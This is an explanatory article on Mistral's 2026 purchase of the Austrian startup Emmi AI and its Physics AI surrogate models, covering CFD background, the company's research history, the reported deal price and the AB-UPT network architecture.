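# Mistral's acquisition of Emmi AI and its Physics AI models

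## What did Mistral buy and launch in May 2026, and what problem do the models address?

On 19 May 2026, the French artificial intelligence company Mistral announced an agreement to buy Emmi AI, an Austrian startup whose neural networks predict how air flows, how heat spreads and how materials deform. Marchandon and Howcroft reported for Reuters that Mistral paid an undisclosed sum. Emmi AI (2026) announced that its founders and a team of more than 30 researchers and engineers would move to Mistral that month. On 27 May, Mistral presented Physics AI, which builds on the startup's work. Before a manufacturer builds a car, a turbine or a chip package, its engineers simulate the object's physical behaviour on computers, and a single simulation can take hours or weeks. Mistral's models learn from the results of past simulations and predict the result of a new one in seconds.

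Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in April 2023. The company develops language models, publishes the weights (the learned parameters) of many of them for others to download and run, and sells mainly to businesses and governments. VentureBeat (2026) reported that it had 1,000 staff in May 2026 and was aiming for €1 billion in revenue that year. Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026) reported that investors led by Samsung Electronics added €3 billion in September, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. At the company's first conference, in Paris, Mensch said it was moving into physics because AI already serves office workers and software developers well, but other kinds of engineers are "underserved".

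### Simulating a car in the wind

Airflow around a car shows what such a simulation involves. Drag, the force with which the air holds the car back, raises fuel consumption and shortens the range of an electric car, so designers want to know it before they settle the shape. They can put a car in a wind tunnel, or they can compute the flow. The computation starts from the governing equations, which relate the physical quantities at each point to one another. For air at road speeds these are the Navier–Stokes equations for a fluid of constant density:

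$$\rho \, \frac{D\mathbf{v}}{Dt} = \mathbf{F} + \mu \, \Delta \mathbf{v} - \nabla p, \qquad \operatorname{div} \mathbf{v} = 0$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the velocity of the air at a given place and time, $D\mathbf{v}/Dt$ is the acceleration of a parcel of air as it moves with the flow, $p$ is the pressure, $\rho$ is the density, $\mu$ is the viscosity (internal friction) and $\mathbf{F}$ is any outside force, such as gravity. The equation on the left is Newton's second law for a small parcel of air, whose mass times acceleration equals the sum of the forces from pressure differences, friction and outside sources. The equation on the right means that as much air flows out of any small region as flows in.

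No formula gives the solution for a shape as complicated as a car, so engineers use a solver, a program that approximates the solution to the equations at a finite number of points. For liquids and gases, this method is called computational fluid dynamics (CFD).

*Fluid Intelligence* (Ashton, Brandstetter and Mishra, 2025) describes the steps of an industrial CFD run. (Brandstetter is a co-founder of Emmi AI, and Ashton, then at the chipmaker NVIDIA, has since joined Mistral.) A designer first draws the car's surface in computer-aided design (CAD) software. The surface must be watertight, with no gaps or intersecting parts. Raw CAD models often have these flaws, and repairing one by hand can take weeks. Software then divides the space around the car into a mesh of small cells, which are finer where the flow changes sharply. The engineer also sets the boundary conditions, which stay fixed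 during the run, such as the speed of the oncoming air and whether the wheels turn.

Turbulence forces a further choice between speed and accuracy. The air behind a car contains eddies of many sizes, the smallest far too small for any practical mesh to capture. Ashton, Fliessbach and colleagues (2024), in *DrivAerML*, expected that computing all of them for a road car would require too much computing power for decades to come. A faster method computes only the average flow and estimates the effect of the eddies with a statistical model. These runs finish within a few hours, but they are unreliable where the flow breaks away from the body. Carmakers also use a more accurate method that computes the larger eddies in those regions and estimates the rest, which takes from a night to a few days.

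Once the engineer has made these choices, the solver starts from a rough guess of the velocity and pressure in every cell. It calculates how far the guess violates the conservation of mass and momentum, corrects the values, and repeats until the imbalance is close to zero. If the flow changes over time, the solver also has to advance in small steps. For a car, these are typically tenths of a millisecond each and must cover several seconds of driving.

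The simulations take a long time because they require so much arithmetic. Ashton, Brandstetter and Mishra's representative example of an accurate simulation of a car or an aeroplane uses a mesh of 500 million cells and 200,000 time steps, with 2,800 operations per cell at each step. That comes to about 280 quadrillion operations for one shape at one speed. Companies split this work among the many processors of a computing cluster.

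*DrivAerML* gives measured figures for a somewhat smaller task. Ashton and colleagues simulated 500 variants of the DrivAer, a generic saloon car that researchers use as a common test object, in air moving at 38.9 metres per second (140 km/h). Each mesh had about 160 million cells, and the layer next to the bodywork was 0.75 millimetres thick. A typical variant took around 40 hours on 1,536 processor cores, or about 61,000 core-hours, which would be seven years on one core. The averaged method takes far less computing time. The 8,000 car simulations of *DrivAerNet++* (2024) took about three million processor-hours, or roughly 375 each.

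The solver produces a set of fields, which are quantities with a value at every point, such as the pressure on the car's surface or the velocity of the air around it. Engineers look at the fields to find problems, such as a region of low pressure behind the rear window that pulls the car back. They also add up pressure and friction over the whole surface to get single numbers, the best known of which is the drag coefficient. If the designer then changes the slope of the rear window, the solver has to run again to compute new fields.

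Simulating solid objects takes different equations but a similar routine. In finite element analysis (FEA), the mesh divides the object itself, and the solver computes how each small element stretches, bends, heats up or breaks under load. Carmakers rely on FEA for crash tests, and BMW Group runs thousands of virtual crashes every week. *CarCrashNet* (Elrefaie, 2026) describes crash simulation as a way to build fewer costly prototypes and revise a design for safety sooner. Crashes are hard to simulate because the parts of a car buckle, fold, touch and tear within a fraction of a second, and each of these events can change what happens elsewhere in the vehicle.

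### Learning from the solver

A surrogate is a fast model used in place of a slow one. To make one for car aerodynamics, engineers first run the solver on hundreds or thousands of car shapes and store the fields. They then train a neural network to predict the field from a shape and its boundary conditions, using an algorithm that adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the difference from the solver's field. This training need not use the Navier–Stokes equations. The trained network can directly estimate the field for a shape that the solver has never processed, often without the mesh of the surrounding space that the solver would need.

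This origin puts a limit on accuracy. Write $S$ for the true flow, $S_r$ for the solver's result and $S_r^{\theta}$ for the surrogate's prediction. Then

$$\lVert S - S_r^{\theta} \rVert \le \lVert S - S_r \rVert + \lVert S_r - S_r^{\theta} \rVert$$

The surrogate's total error is at most the solver's own error plus the surrogate's error in imitating the solver. More training data of the same kind and a larger network reduce only the imitation error. Ashton and colleagues concluded in *Fluid Intelligence* that a network trained on averaged, low-accuracy simulations cannot be more accurate than those simulations, however many are used.

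A surrogate also reproduces the biases of the simulation set-up used to train it. *DrivAerML* and *DrivAerNet++* both contain the saloon version of the DrivAer, but they simulate it differently. In *DrivAerML* the wheels stand still and the solver computes the larger eddies; in *DrivAerNet++* the wheels turn, the mesh is about seven times coarser and the solver computes only averages. Ashton, Brandstetter and Mishra found little overlap between the drag coefficients in the two collections, and warned that training one model on both might not improve its predictions for such a car. "Seconds instead of hours" therefore refers only to reproducing the results of a given solver with given settings. Measurements are needed to check whether the solver was right about the real car.

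### The offering of 27 May

*Introducing physics AI at Mistral* (Mistral, 2026) describes Physics AI as a class of models of this type. They learn from solver outputs, and sometimes from measurements, to map geometry and boundary conditions to full physical fields in a single forward pass. This means the data go through the network's layers once, whereas a solver corrects its answer repeatedly. According to Mistral, a forward pass takes on the order of seconds on a single GPU, while a conventional simulation takes hours to weeks of computing per design variant. The car figures above fall in the lower part of that range, and Mistral gave no example of a run that takes weeks.

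Mistral sees three uses. The most obvious is designing the shape of products such as car bodies, wings, chip packages and motors. Engineers who now compare a handful of variants could, in Mistral's words, explore thousands "in the time a single simulation used to take". The claim holds for the saloon car in *DrivAerML* if one prediction takes ten seconds, because a single GPU could then make 14,400 predictions in the 40 hours the cluster needed for one variant. This excludes the solver runs for the training data and the later checks on the chosen designs. Mistral also expects models to propose designs themselves, and simulation to be available early enough and simple enough for non-specialists to use.

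The same speed could help engineers design the tooling and manufacturing process for a part. They usually settle the shape of a mould and the temperatures, pressures and timings of the process one after the other. A fast model would let them vary both together and find likely defects before anyone cuts the tool.

Digital twins are a different kind of application because the product already exists. A digital twin is a virtual model of a physical asset, such as a turbine, a battery or a power grid, that is kept up to date with data from the asset. A solver that takes 40 hours can't keep up with a machine whose condition changes by the minute. A model that produces results in seconds could, and an operator could use it to predict failures or test new settings without stopping the machine.

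In the same post, Mistral said that Physics AI does not replace solvers in every regime. It expects Physics AI to handle most of the repeated runs while a design is still changing, and reserves solvers for verification and unusual cases. In the car example, engineers would screen thousands of bodies with the surrogate and send the best few to the cluster. Four days earlier, Mistral (2026) had made a broader claim in its statement on the purchase, writing that Emmi AI enables companies to "replace multi-day computations with real-time simulations". The narrower claim fits the research better. In *Fluid Intelligence*, Ashton, Brandstetter and Mishra judged that the best surrogates were approaching solver accuracy for specific uses, but they left open how well the models cope with cases unlike their training data.

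Physics AI works differently from a language model, even one trained on simulation data. Mistral's better-known products split text into tokens from a fixed list and learn by predicting the next token. Pressure and velocity are continuous quantities, so a physics model learns by reducing the numerical difference between its predicted field and the solver's. It also needs information that a language model can often infer from context. The style of a text usually shows whether it comes from an encyclopaedia or a chat forum, but nothing comparable in a pressure field identifies the turbulence method used to compute it, so someone has to specify the method.

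Mistral wants one Physics AI model to serve a whole family of designs, including shapes that were not in the training data. It distinguishes this from a regression on a single geometry, which fits a curve to data from one shape. For one fixed car body, an engineer could fit drag against wind speed from a few dozen runs, but the curve would be useless for the next body. Generalizing to new shapes is the most demanding of Mistral's claims, since the value of the product depends on it and a buyer can test it only on new designs. Mistral wrote that the same class of model transfers from aerospace to energy or electronics after retraining or fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specific dataset), but it did not claim that a single trained model covers all of engineering. Dotson (2026), in *Mistral introduces Crashtral to bring physics AI simulations to automotive engineering*, reported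 that Brandstetter thought it might be difficult to use one model across many engineering domains.

The post contained no model to download, no price and no accuracy figures. It mentioned AB-UPT, an architecture that Emmi AI published in 2025, but only as an example of a design that can handle industrial-scale problems. A companion post, Mistral's *Physics AI research that’s shaping the industry* (2026), listed the scientific papers behind the offering, several with links to their code. Readers could look up test results for the research models there. The Next Web's *Mistral buys Vienna’s Emmi AI to put physics into its industrial pitch* (2026) had described the trade-off in surrogate models as a controlled loss of resolution in return for speed. Mistral gave no figure for that loss in its commercial offering.

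Mistral thus announced a capability and a service in May. It named ASML, Airbus, Safran and Siemens Energy as partners and asked interested manufacturers to get in touch. A day later, Mistral's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026) described Physics AI as one component of "Mistral for Industrial Engineering", a package that also includes engineering expertise and robotics. It was not until October that Mistral and NVIDIA said they would introduce open datasets and benchmarks for AI in engineering. The first named model, Crashtral, followed on 3 December. It predicts how a car's structure deforms in a frontal impact. Mistral calls it its first physics foundation model, offers it as an early preview and plans to release the weights in January 2027.

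## Who built Emmi AI, and what did it have to offer?

Emmi AI was 17 months old when Mistral agreed to buy it, but the research behind it was older. Johannes Brandstetter, a physicist who had switched to machine learning, started a simulation group at Johannes Kepler University (JKU) in Linz, Austria, in 2023. He founded the company in December 2024 with Dennis Just and Miks Mikelsons, who ran the business side. By May 2026 the company had 30 to 35 employees, a series of published models and one named commercial partner. It had not published any revenue figures or named any manufacturer as a paying customer.

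### The research group in Linz

Brandstetter writes on his personal website that he began his career in particle physics, spending several years on the CMS experiment at CERN and co-authoring papers on the Higgs boson. After finishing his doctorate in 2018, he joined Sepp Hochreiter's group in Linz. Hochreiter had co-invented the LSTM, a neural network that was a standard choice for text and other sequences before transformers. Brandstetter stayed for two and a half years, then moved to Amsterdam, where he worked in Max Welling's machine-learning laboratory and, for two years, at Microsoft Research.

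In Amsterdam he concentrated on partial differential equations (PDEs), which relate how a quantity changes over time to how it varies in space. The Navier–Stokes equations describe airflow, for example, and other PDEs describe how heat spreads or how a beam bends. In *Building the Frontier Lab for Industrial Engineering*, Brandstetter (2026) recalled that using neural networks to learn the solutions was "a niche pursuit" when he started more than six years earlier, which would have been during his time with Hochreiter. One of his 2023 papers, *PDE-Refiner*, addressed a basic weakness of the approach. A network that predicts a flow step by step feeds each prediction into the next, so small errors can build up over a long simulation.

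At Microsoft he also applied these methods to weather and climate. He helped design Aurora, which Emmi AI calls the world's first foundation model for weather forecasting (a foundation model is pre-trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks). The word "first" is doubtful because Brandstetter had presented a paper on ClimaX, "a foundation model for weather and climate", in October 2023. Weather forecasting was an important precedent. Forecasters had long relied on numerical solvers, and neural networks had learned to make similar predictions much faster.

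Brandstetter returned to Linz that same month to start his group at JKU. He argued that many industrial processes follow similar underlying patterns, yet engineers need different specialised software for each and must rerun the whole simulation whenever a setting changes. He wanted to use neural networks for industrial-scale simulations and to make Linz, a centre of Austrian industry, a centre for this research too.

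Digitalisation World's *AI innovation hub launches in Europe* reported that Hochreiter founded the company NXAI in December 2023 with two business partners, Netural X and PIERER Digital Holding, in close collaboration with JKU. NXAI started with language models built on xLSTM, a new version of Hochreiter's network. In February 2024 Brandstetter, while still employed by the university, also became head of NXAI's simulation research, which the company called AI4Simulation.

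Two of the seven papers that Mistral lists as groundwork for Physics AI predate Emmi AI. The first, from 19 February 2024, introduced the Universal Physics Transformer (UPT), a general design for learning simulations that use either a grid or moving particles. The second, from 14 November 2024, presented NeuralDEM, a model for industrial processes such as fluidised bed reactors, in which gas flows up through a bed of grains. Emmi AI later published NeuralDEM's code and data under its own name, but the paper came out 20 days before the company was formally founded.

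### Founders, money and location

Emmi AI's *Imprint*, the legal notice on its website, dates the founding declaration to 4 December 2024 and lists Just as managing director. Just became chief executive, Brandstetter chief scientist and Mikelsons chief operating officer. The company's biographies give much less detail about Just and Mikelsons than about Brandstetter. They describe Just as a serial founder and Mikelsons as experienced in building organisations, but name no earlier company for either. Brandstetter credited them with the entrepreneurial skills he lacked and with encouraging him to "go big". The company's name honours Emmy Noether, the mathematician who showed how conservation laws in physics follow from symmetries.

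Accounts of Emmi AI's origin differ slightly. Tech.eu's *Austria's Emmi AI raises €15M to bring real-time AI simulations* traced the startup to NXAI's simulation group, while Invest in Austria's *Mistral AI acquires Austrian AI startup Emmi AI* (2026) called it a spin-off of both NXAI and JKU. Both accounts make sense, since Brandstetter led groups at both institutions. CEE Legal Matters' *Dorda and Oberhammer Advise on Emmi AI's EUR 15 Million Seed Financing* reported that NXAI also held shares in the startup but did not give the size of the stake.

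In April 2025 Emmi AI raised €15 million in a seed round led by the venture capital firms 3VC, Speedinvest, Serena and PUSH. The founders planned to spend the money on hiring, their simulation platform and expansion into more industries. Emmi AI announced the round as the largest seed investment ever in an Austrian startup, and its law firm, DORDA, called it "by far the largest". Tech.eu and Invest in Austria repeated the claim, but none of the four said how large the previous record was.

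Emmi AI is based in Linz. Its legal notice lists a registered office at Bürgerstraße 6 in Linz and an entry in the register of the city's regional court, and its press kit gives Linz as its headquarters. Austria's economy ministry also called it a Linz company in a press release about a ministerial visit in July 2026, APA-OTS's *Hattmannsdorfer und Pröll* (2026). Several reports put the company in Vienna, including The Next Web's headline on the purchase and Tech.eu's funding database, although Tech.eu's own article on the seed round had placed it in Linz.

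Not all of the staff worked there, however. According to the press kit, the company had more than 30 people of 11 nationalities in eight locations. Invest in Austria put the number at around 35, including researchers from JKU, Oxford and Harvard. The sale announcement, published by Latvia's investment agency as *Mistral AI acquires Latvian-co-founded physics AI platform Emmi AI* (LIAA, 2026), placed the team in Austria, Germany and Lithuania. (Mikelsons is the Latvian co-founder.) In January 2026 the company hired Dominik Nuss to lead its engineers from Munich. He came from Wayve, which develops self-driving software, and had worked at Mercedes-Benz before that. The company wanted him to expand its work with large companies and with makers of simulation software (Emmi AI, 2026).

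### What it had published

The table lists the company's main releases between its founding and the sale. It leaves out the two 2024 papers but includes the later release of NeuralDEM's code and data.

| Date | Release | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | GP-UPT | A model of the airflow around cars, for meshes of 20 million cells |
| 23 June 2025 | AB-UPT | The next version, for meshes of more than 100 million cells |
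| 3 September 2025 | NeuralDEM, open release | The 2024 model of flowing grains, with its data |
| 8 October 2025 | GyroSwin | A model of turbulence in the plasma of fusion reactors, with code |
| 17 October 2025 | AB-UPT technical report | Tests on two more datasets, one for cars and one for aircraft |
| 25 November 2025 | *Fluid Intelligence* | A review of AI foundation models for CFD, with Ashton and Mishra |
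| 1 December 2025 | Transonic wing dataset | About 30,000 simulations of wings near the speed of sound |
| 2026 | Noether | A software framework for training and testing physics models |
| 10 February 2026 | NeuralMould | A model of plastic flowing into a mould |
| 18 March 2026 | Cadmould AI Solver | An injection-moulding product of the software company SIMCON, built with Emmi AI |

AB-UPT was the central piece of work. JKU's publication record for *AB-UPT* (2025) still carries the summary of the earlier version, GP-UPT. GP-UPT could learn first from less accurate simulations that needed less computing, then from accurate ones. This meant it needed less than half as many accurate simulations as a model trained on those alone. By October 2025, Emmi AI was claiming in *AB-UPT Sets New Benchmarks Across Major CFD Datasets* (2025) that AB-UPT had the best results on all major public CFD datasets.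 The company used the same architecture for wings and, in a modified form, for injection moulding.

Emmi AI also used the wing data in a public demonstration, *NeuralWing*. Visitors can change a wing and have the model search within seconds for a shape with more lift for its drag. *NeuralWing* demonstrates the model's speed well, but it is a weak test of how the model would handle an entirely different wing design, because the simulations vary only four measurements of the wing and two properties of the oncoming air.

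Noether packages the tools for this work. It can train AB-UPT and three other types of network on several public car datasets and on the company's wing data. Emmi AI's *Noether Framework Documentation* also covers a heat-transfer example, in which a network predicts the velocity, pressure and temperature of the air around a heatsink. Small problems may need only modest hardware. In the company's own benchmark on a simple car dataset, AB-UPT took 5.7 minutes on a single NVIDIA H100 and 135 minutes on a laptop.

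Little of this was free for commercial use. Anyone may use and modify the *Noether* software for research and development, but a company must buy a licence to use it in production. Emmi AI based these terms on Mistral's own non-production licence. It released *NeuralDEM* and *AB-UPT* under a Creative Commons licence that allows academics to build on the work but excludes commercial use.

### Products and customers

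When Mistral announced the purchase, Brandstetter named three industrial problems that Emmi AI had worked on: stabilising power grids in real time, simulating injection moulding, and testing the safety of cars. Emmi AI had a public model and a named partner only for injection moulding. Mistral's research list of May 2026 contains no paper on power grids or crashes, and its crash model appeared in December, more than six months after the sale.

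In injection moulding, a machine presses molten plastic into a mould through one or more openings, called gates. If the plastic solidifies too early, it doesn't fill the mould. Engineers therefore use simulations to choose gate positions, the material and the process settings. Emmi AI's NeuralMould model takes these choices and the mould's shape as input, and predicts the pressure, temperature and shear rate (how fast neighbouring layers of plastic slide past each other) as the mould fills. It learned from more than a million simulated fillings with thousands of materials, according to the company's *NeuralMould* (2026).

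The company reports a relative error of about 5% for the model, measured against a conventional solver rather than real moulded parts. The claims about speed are inconsistent. On the model's product page, Emmi AI advertises a 200-fold speed-up, but the times it gives there, one to two seconds instead of 30 to 60 minutes, imply a speed-up of 900 to 3,600 times. SIMCON claimed "up to 1000 times faster" for the Cadmould AI Solver.

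SIMCON, a German company that has sold injection-moulding software for more than 30 years, presented the new product as an addition to its existing solver, which still does the final check before production. Emmi AI had gone further in its own marketing in November 2025, when it said its "large engineering models", pre-trained models meant to serve a whole industrial field, "replace solvers, work everywhere".

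The Cadmould AI Solver was also at an early stage. In March 2026 SIMCON offered a free, browser-based research preview and invited manufacturers to test the model on their own parts. It could not yet predict shrinkage and warpage, the changes in a part's shape as it cools, and SIMCON promised its test partners early access to those features. The launch shows that an established software company thought the technology good enough to release under its own name, but not that manufacturers were paying for it.

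Emmi AI said that it had signed its first contracts with large companies in early 2025, and that engineering teams at Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, were using its technology. In its press kit, it also mentioned "leading European industrial groups", but it named none of these companies. The only testimonial on the NeuralMould page appears under a heading about trust from leading manufacturers, but comes from the chief executive of SIMCON, a software company. A toolmaker, Richter Werkzeugbau, supplied the mould shape for one of the page's illustrations, but Emmi AI did not say whether Richter was a customer.

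Emmi AI also did not publish its sales, profit or number of contracts. The €15 million it raised from investors is the only financial figure it made public before the sale.

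## What did Mistral pay, and what became of the company?

Neither company disclosed the terms, but press reports valued Emmi AI at roughly €300 million to €330 million and said Mistral paid in a mix of cash and its own shares. Those shares rose in value with Mistral's next funding round, in September 2026. The increase was about 50% if the sellers had received them at the previous round's price. Emmi AI's staff joined existing Mistral teams, and Mistral offers the models built on their work under its own name.

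### From first meeting to closing

Brandstetter says he met Arthur Mensch and they reached an agreement within ten days. Serena, one of Emmi AI's investors, had also backed Koyeb, a Paris cloud company that Mistral agreed to buy in February 2026. Chambers' *Walter Billet advised Koyeb's founders and financial shareholders* lists Serena among the sellers in that deal. Serena's earlier experience with Mistral may have made the Emmi AI negotiation easier.

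DORDA, which advised Emmi AI and its founders, listed eight law firms on the deal, and Mikelsons thanked his lawyers for "countless late night iterations" on the contract. According to DORDA's list, the sellers were the three founders, the four venture capital firms from the seed round, and NXAI. How they divided the proceeds is not public.

On 19 May the companies announced a "definitive agreement", a binding contract under which the buyer takes ownership only at closing, once both sides have met any remaining conditions. The Next Web wrote that day that Mistral "has acquired" the startup, while DORDA wrote that the team would move to Mistral at closing, which was still to come. Emmi AI expected the move in May. The deal seems to have closed on schedule. In *Hallo, Deutschland!*, a post of 28 September 2026, Mistral dated the acquisition to May and wrote that more than 30 physicists, researchers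 and engineers had joined.

### The reported price

French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Buys Vienna's Emmi AI In +€300M Bid* cites unnamed sources who put the value "close to €300M" in cash and stock, although its headline says more than €300 million. Sifted, a news site that covers European startups, reported up to €330 million in cash and shares, based on internal documents. In September, Kitson (2026) repeated €330 million as an estimate in *Mistral makes third acquisition of 2026*.

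Both reports could be correct. "Up to" may mean that part of the payment depends on conditions, such as the founders staying for a set period, and the rest could be close to €300 million. Sifted's figure is better supported, since documents are usually more reliable than unnamed sources about the price of a deal, but Mistral has confirmed neither figure.

Either price was high for a company with no published revenue. At €330 million, Mistral would have paid 22 times what Emmi AI had raised from investors a year earlier. Paying that price entirely in cash would have used almost a fifth of the €1.7 billion Mistral had raised in September 2025, according to figures from its law firm (Orrick, 2026). Mistral therefore had a good reason to pay partly in shares.

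Mistral's first acquisition, Koyeb, was much smaller. Since 2021, Koyeb had been developing a cloud platform that let developers run AI applications without managing the servers. French Tech Journal gave an estimated valuation of €24.3 million, and by that figure Emmi AI cost twelve to fourteen times as much. Techzine's *Mistral AI secures its first acquisition with Koyeb* reported that 13 employees, including the three co-founders, would join Mistral's engineering team in March. Emmi AI was several years younger than Koyeb. It had two to three times as many people, which explains only a small part of the difference in price. French Tech Journal interpreted the Emmi AI deal as a bet that simulating the physical world would give Mistral a business that competitors could not easily take.

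### What the shares may be worth now

Mistral is not listed on a stock exchange, so its shares are repriced mainly when investors put in money. The September 2025 round valued the company at €11.7 billion. A year later, it was valued at more than €21 billion. That figure includes the €3 billion of new money, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, so the shares that existed before the round were worth about €18 billion.

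Suppose that Mistral paid the whole €330 million in shares, at the price of September 2025. In millions of euros, the sellers' shares would then have been worth

$$330 \times \frac{18}{11.7} \approx 508$$

after the September 2026 round. The calculation uses €18 billion because the other €3 billion is money that the new investors brought in, in return for new shares. Using the full €21 billion would give €592 million and overstate the gain.

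The result depends on three assumptions. The first is that Mistral paid no cash. Both press reports contradict this, but neither gave the split between cash and shares. A split was reported for Mistral's purchase in September 2026 of Pimento, a Paris startup that makes AI-generated advertisements. Kitson, citing Konsulteer, wrote that Mistral paid €12.7 million, of which €3.6 million was in cash and the rest, about 72%, in new shares. The table shows how the mix would change the result for Emmi AI.

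| Part of the €330 million paid in shares | Cash (€ million) | Shares at the September 2026 price (€ million) | Total (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 330 | 0 | 330 |
| 50% | 165 | 254 | 419 |
| 72%, as reported for Pimento | 92 | 366 | 458 |
| All | 0 | 508 | 508 |

The issue price is also unknown. *Mistral is in funding talks at a €20bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that by 12 June, less than a month after the Emmi AI announcement, Mistral was in talks to raise about €3 billion at a valuation of roughly €20 billion. In May, the sellers and Mistral may have expected such an increase and agreed on a higher share price than the previous September's. If they had already valued Mistral at €18 billion, the September round would have added nothing to the €330 million.

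Finally, the calculation leaves out dilution. Whenever Mistral issues shares to staff or to the owners of companies it buys, each existing share represents a smaller part of the company. Issuing €330 million of new shares at the old price to buy Emmi AI would alone have increased the number of shares by 2.8%, which lowers the result from €508 million to about €494 million.

A value of €1 billion for the deal also circulated in May. Mistral would need a valuation of about €35.5 billion for €330 million in shares issued at the September 2025 price to be worth that much. The September 2026 round valued the existing shares at about half of that, so the €1 billion figure was a guess about Mistral's future share price.

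Reports of a price can differ widely when the deal includes shares, as they did for Pimento. *Mistral buys Paris adtech startup Pimento in its third acquisition of 2026* (Dina, 2026) compared two figures, €3.8 million from the French news site L'Informé and €12.7 million from Sifted, which had again seen documents. L'Informé's figure is close to the cash part alone, so it may have left out the shares. Both published figures for Emmi AI include shares, which may be why they are much closer together.

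### A purchase made for the staff

Brandstetter called the sale an acqui-hire, a purchase made mainly for a company's staff rather than its sales, customers or existing products. Much of what Mistral did fits the term. Mistral said the founders and all the staff would join its Science and Applied AI teams, and it did not present Emmi AI as a continuing, separate subsidiary. Emmi AI also appears to have had little existing business to buy, since it had named only one commercial partner.

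Mistral paid about €9 million to €11 million per employee for this expertise, based on a price of €300 million to €330 million and a staff of 30 to 35, compared with €1.9 million per employee at Koyeb. The money went to the shareholders, and most employees may have received little or nothing. The price also covered the company's software, simulation data and trained models, and Mistral wrote that the purchase "significantly enriches its products and expertise". However, that work would have been hard to develop further without the team, and much of the research behind it was already public.

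Mistral's later acquisitions in 2026 were also small teams. After buying Pimento, it moved the staff to Vibe, its AI assistant, and a person familiar with the deal told L'Informé that the developers' skills mattered more to Mistral than the customers. In November it bought SkipLabs, a French startup with six employees. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral rachète SkipLabs et crée une équipe dédiée aux langages* (2026) reported that they would join a new team called Language and work on ways to check code written by AI agents. Among the four acquired teams with a published headcount or price, Emmi AI was the largest and had by far the highest reported price.

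### Linz, Munich and the Emmi name

Emmi AI announced that Linz would become an official Mistral office, alongside Paris, London, Amsterdam, Munich, San Francisco and Singapore. It also said Mistral would hire more specialists in Austria, Germany and Lithuania. DORDA repeated the plan for Linz. Mistral's statement of 23 May used much of the same text but left out the office and the local hiring.

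The Linz site was still active on 22 July, two months after the sale, when Austria's economy minister, Wolfgang Hattmannsdorfer, and the state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, visited it. Hattmannsdorfer took Mistral's interest as proof of the quality of Austrian research and training. The ministry's press release, published by APA-OTS, still called the company Emmi AI and Brandstetter its co-founder and chief scientist. The release's workforce figures matched those in Emmi AI's press kit, so they are weak evidence that everyone had stayed. Brandstetter, who had just sold his company after a single large funding round, said that technology companies like his need access to finance in their growth phase too.

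Since then, Mistral has put more emphasis on Munich. It already had an office there in May, and on 28 September it opened a German hub in the city for research on Physics AI and industrial AI, with engineers who work directly with customers. IT Finanzmagazin's *Mistral eröffnet Hub in München* (2026) described Emmi AI as the foundation of the hub. Mistral had about 30 employees in Germany, not all of them necessarily from Emmi AI, whose team also worked in Austria and Lithuania. It planned to have about 100 in Germany by the end of 2027 and said the Munich hub would "anchor" its hiring in research, engineering and applied AI. The announcement did not mention Linz, and Mistral has set no comparable public target for the Austrian office. Still, the research group may well remain in Linz, where it can recruit from the university.

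The new products, Physics AI and Crashtral, do not use the Emmi AI name. Brandstetter was still speaking to the press about the work when Mistral introduced Crashtral, more than six months after he agreed to sell.

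## How can a neural network predict the airflow that a solver computes?

AB-UPT, the best-documented model that came to Mistral with Emmi AI, predicts airflow point by point. The network receives a car's shape as a set of points on its surface. It calculates how a small sample of points on the car and in the surrounding air influence one another, then uses that sample to predict pressure, friction and velocity anywhere else. The version for the DrivAerML saloon has 8.8 million parameters, very few compared with language models. It learned only from a solver's results, without using the Navier–Stokes equations.

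### The learning task

A solver turns the shape of a car and a set of boundary conditions into fields. The network has to learn the same map:

$$\mathcal{G}: (\text{geometry},\ \text{boundary conditions}) \;\longmapsto\; (p_s,\ \boldsymbol{\tau}_w,\ p,\ \mathbf{v},\ \boldsymbol{\omega})$$

On the car's surface, $p_s$ is the pressure and $\boldsymbol{\tau}_w$ is the wall shear stress, the air's friction force per unit area. In the air around the car, $p$ is the pressure, $\mathbf{v}$ is the velocity and $\boldsymbol{\omega}$ is the vorticity, which measures how fast the air rotates locally and about which axis. Pressure is a single number and the other quantities have three components each, so the network predicts four numbers for each point on the surface and seven for each point in the air.

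Mathematicians call a map from functions to functions an operator, and a field is a function because it has a value at every point in space. Alkin, Fürst and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Physics Transformers*, therefore describe the task as operator learning. In practice, this means that the network should predict the same field whether an engineer evaluates it at a thousand points or at ten million. Training can use only a finite number of points, and it adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the average squared error at those points:

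$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\lVert \hat{\mathbf{y}}_\theta(\mathbf{x}_{ik};\, \mathcal{M}_i) - \mathbf{y}_i(\mathbf{x}_{ik}) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of cars, $K$ the number of points sampled per car, $\mathcal{M}_i$ the shape of car $i$ and $\mathbf{x}_{ik}$ the position of a sampled point. The solver's values at that point are $\mathbf{y}_i$, and the network's are $\hat{\mathbf{y}}_\theta$.

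The formula has no boundary conditions because all the cars in *DrivAerML* have stationary wheels and face the same wind. A network trained on them has no input for wind speed, so it can't predict the airflow at other speeds. When conditions vary, they become extra inputs. *AB-UPT for Automotive and Aerospace Applications* (Alkin, Kurle and colleagues, 2025) trained the network on aircraft at different angles of attack (the tilt of the wing against the oncoming air) and used the angle to scale and shift the numbers inside every layer.

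The formula also has no time variable. The solver computes the eddies behind a car over thousands of small time steps, but the training data contain only one time-averaged flow for each car, and the network predicts that average directly.

### Attention and its cost

The pressure behind the rear window depends on the shape of the whole car, so the network needs a way to combine information from distant points. Transformers do this with attention. AB-UPT represents each point as a token, a list of 192 numbers that at first encodes only the point's position. From each token it computes three more lists, called the query, the key and the value, using matrices that it learns in training. Stacking these lists for all $N$ tokens gives the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and attention combines them as follows:

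$$\operatorname{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

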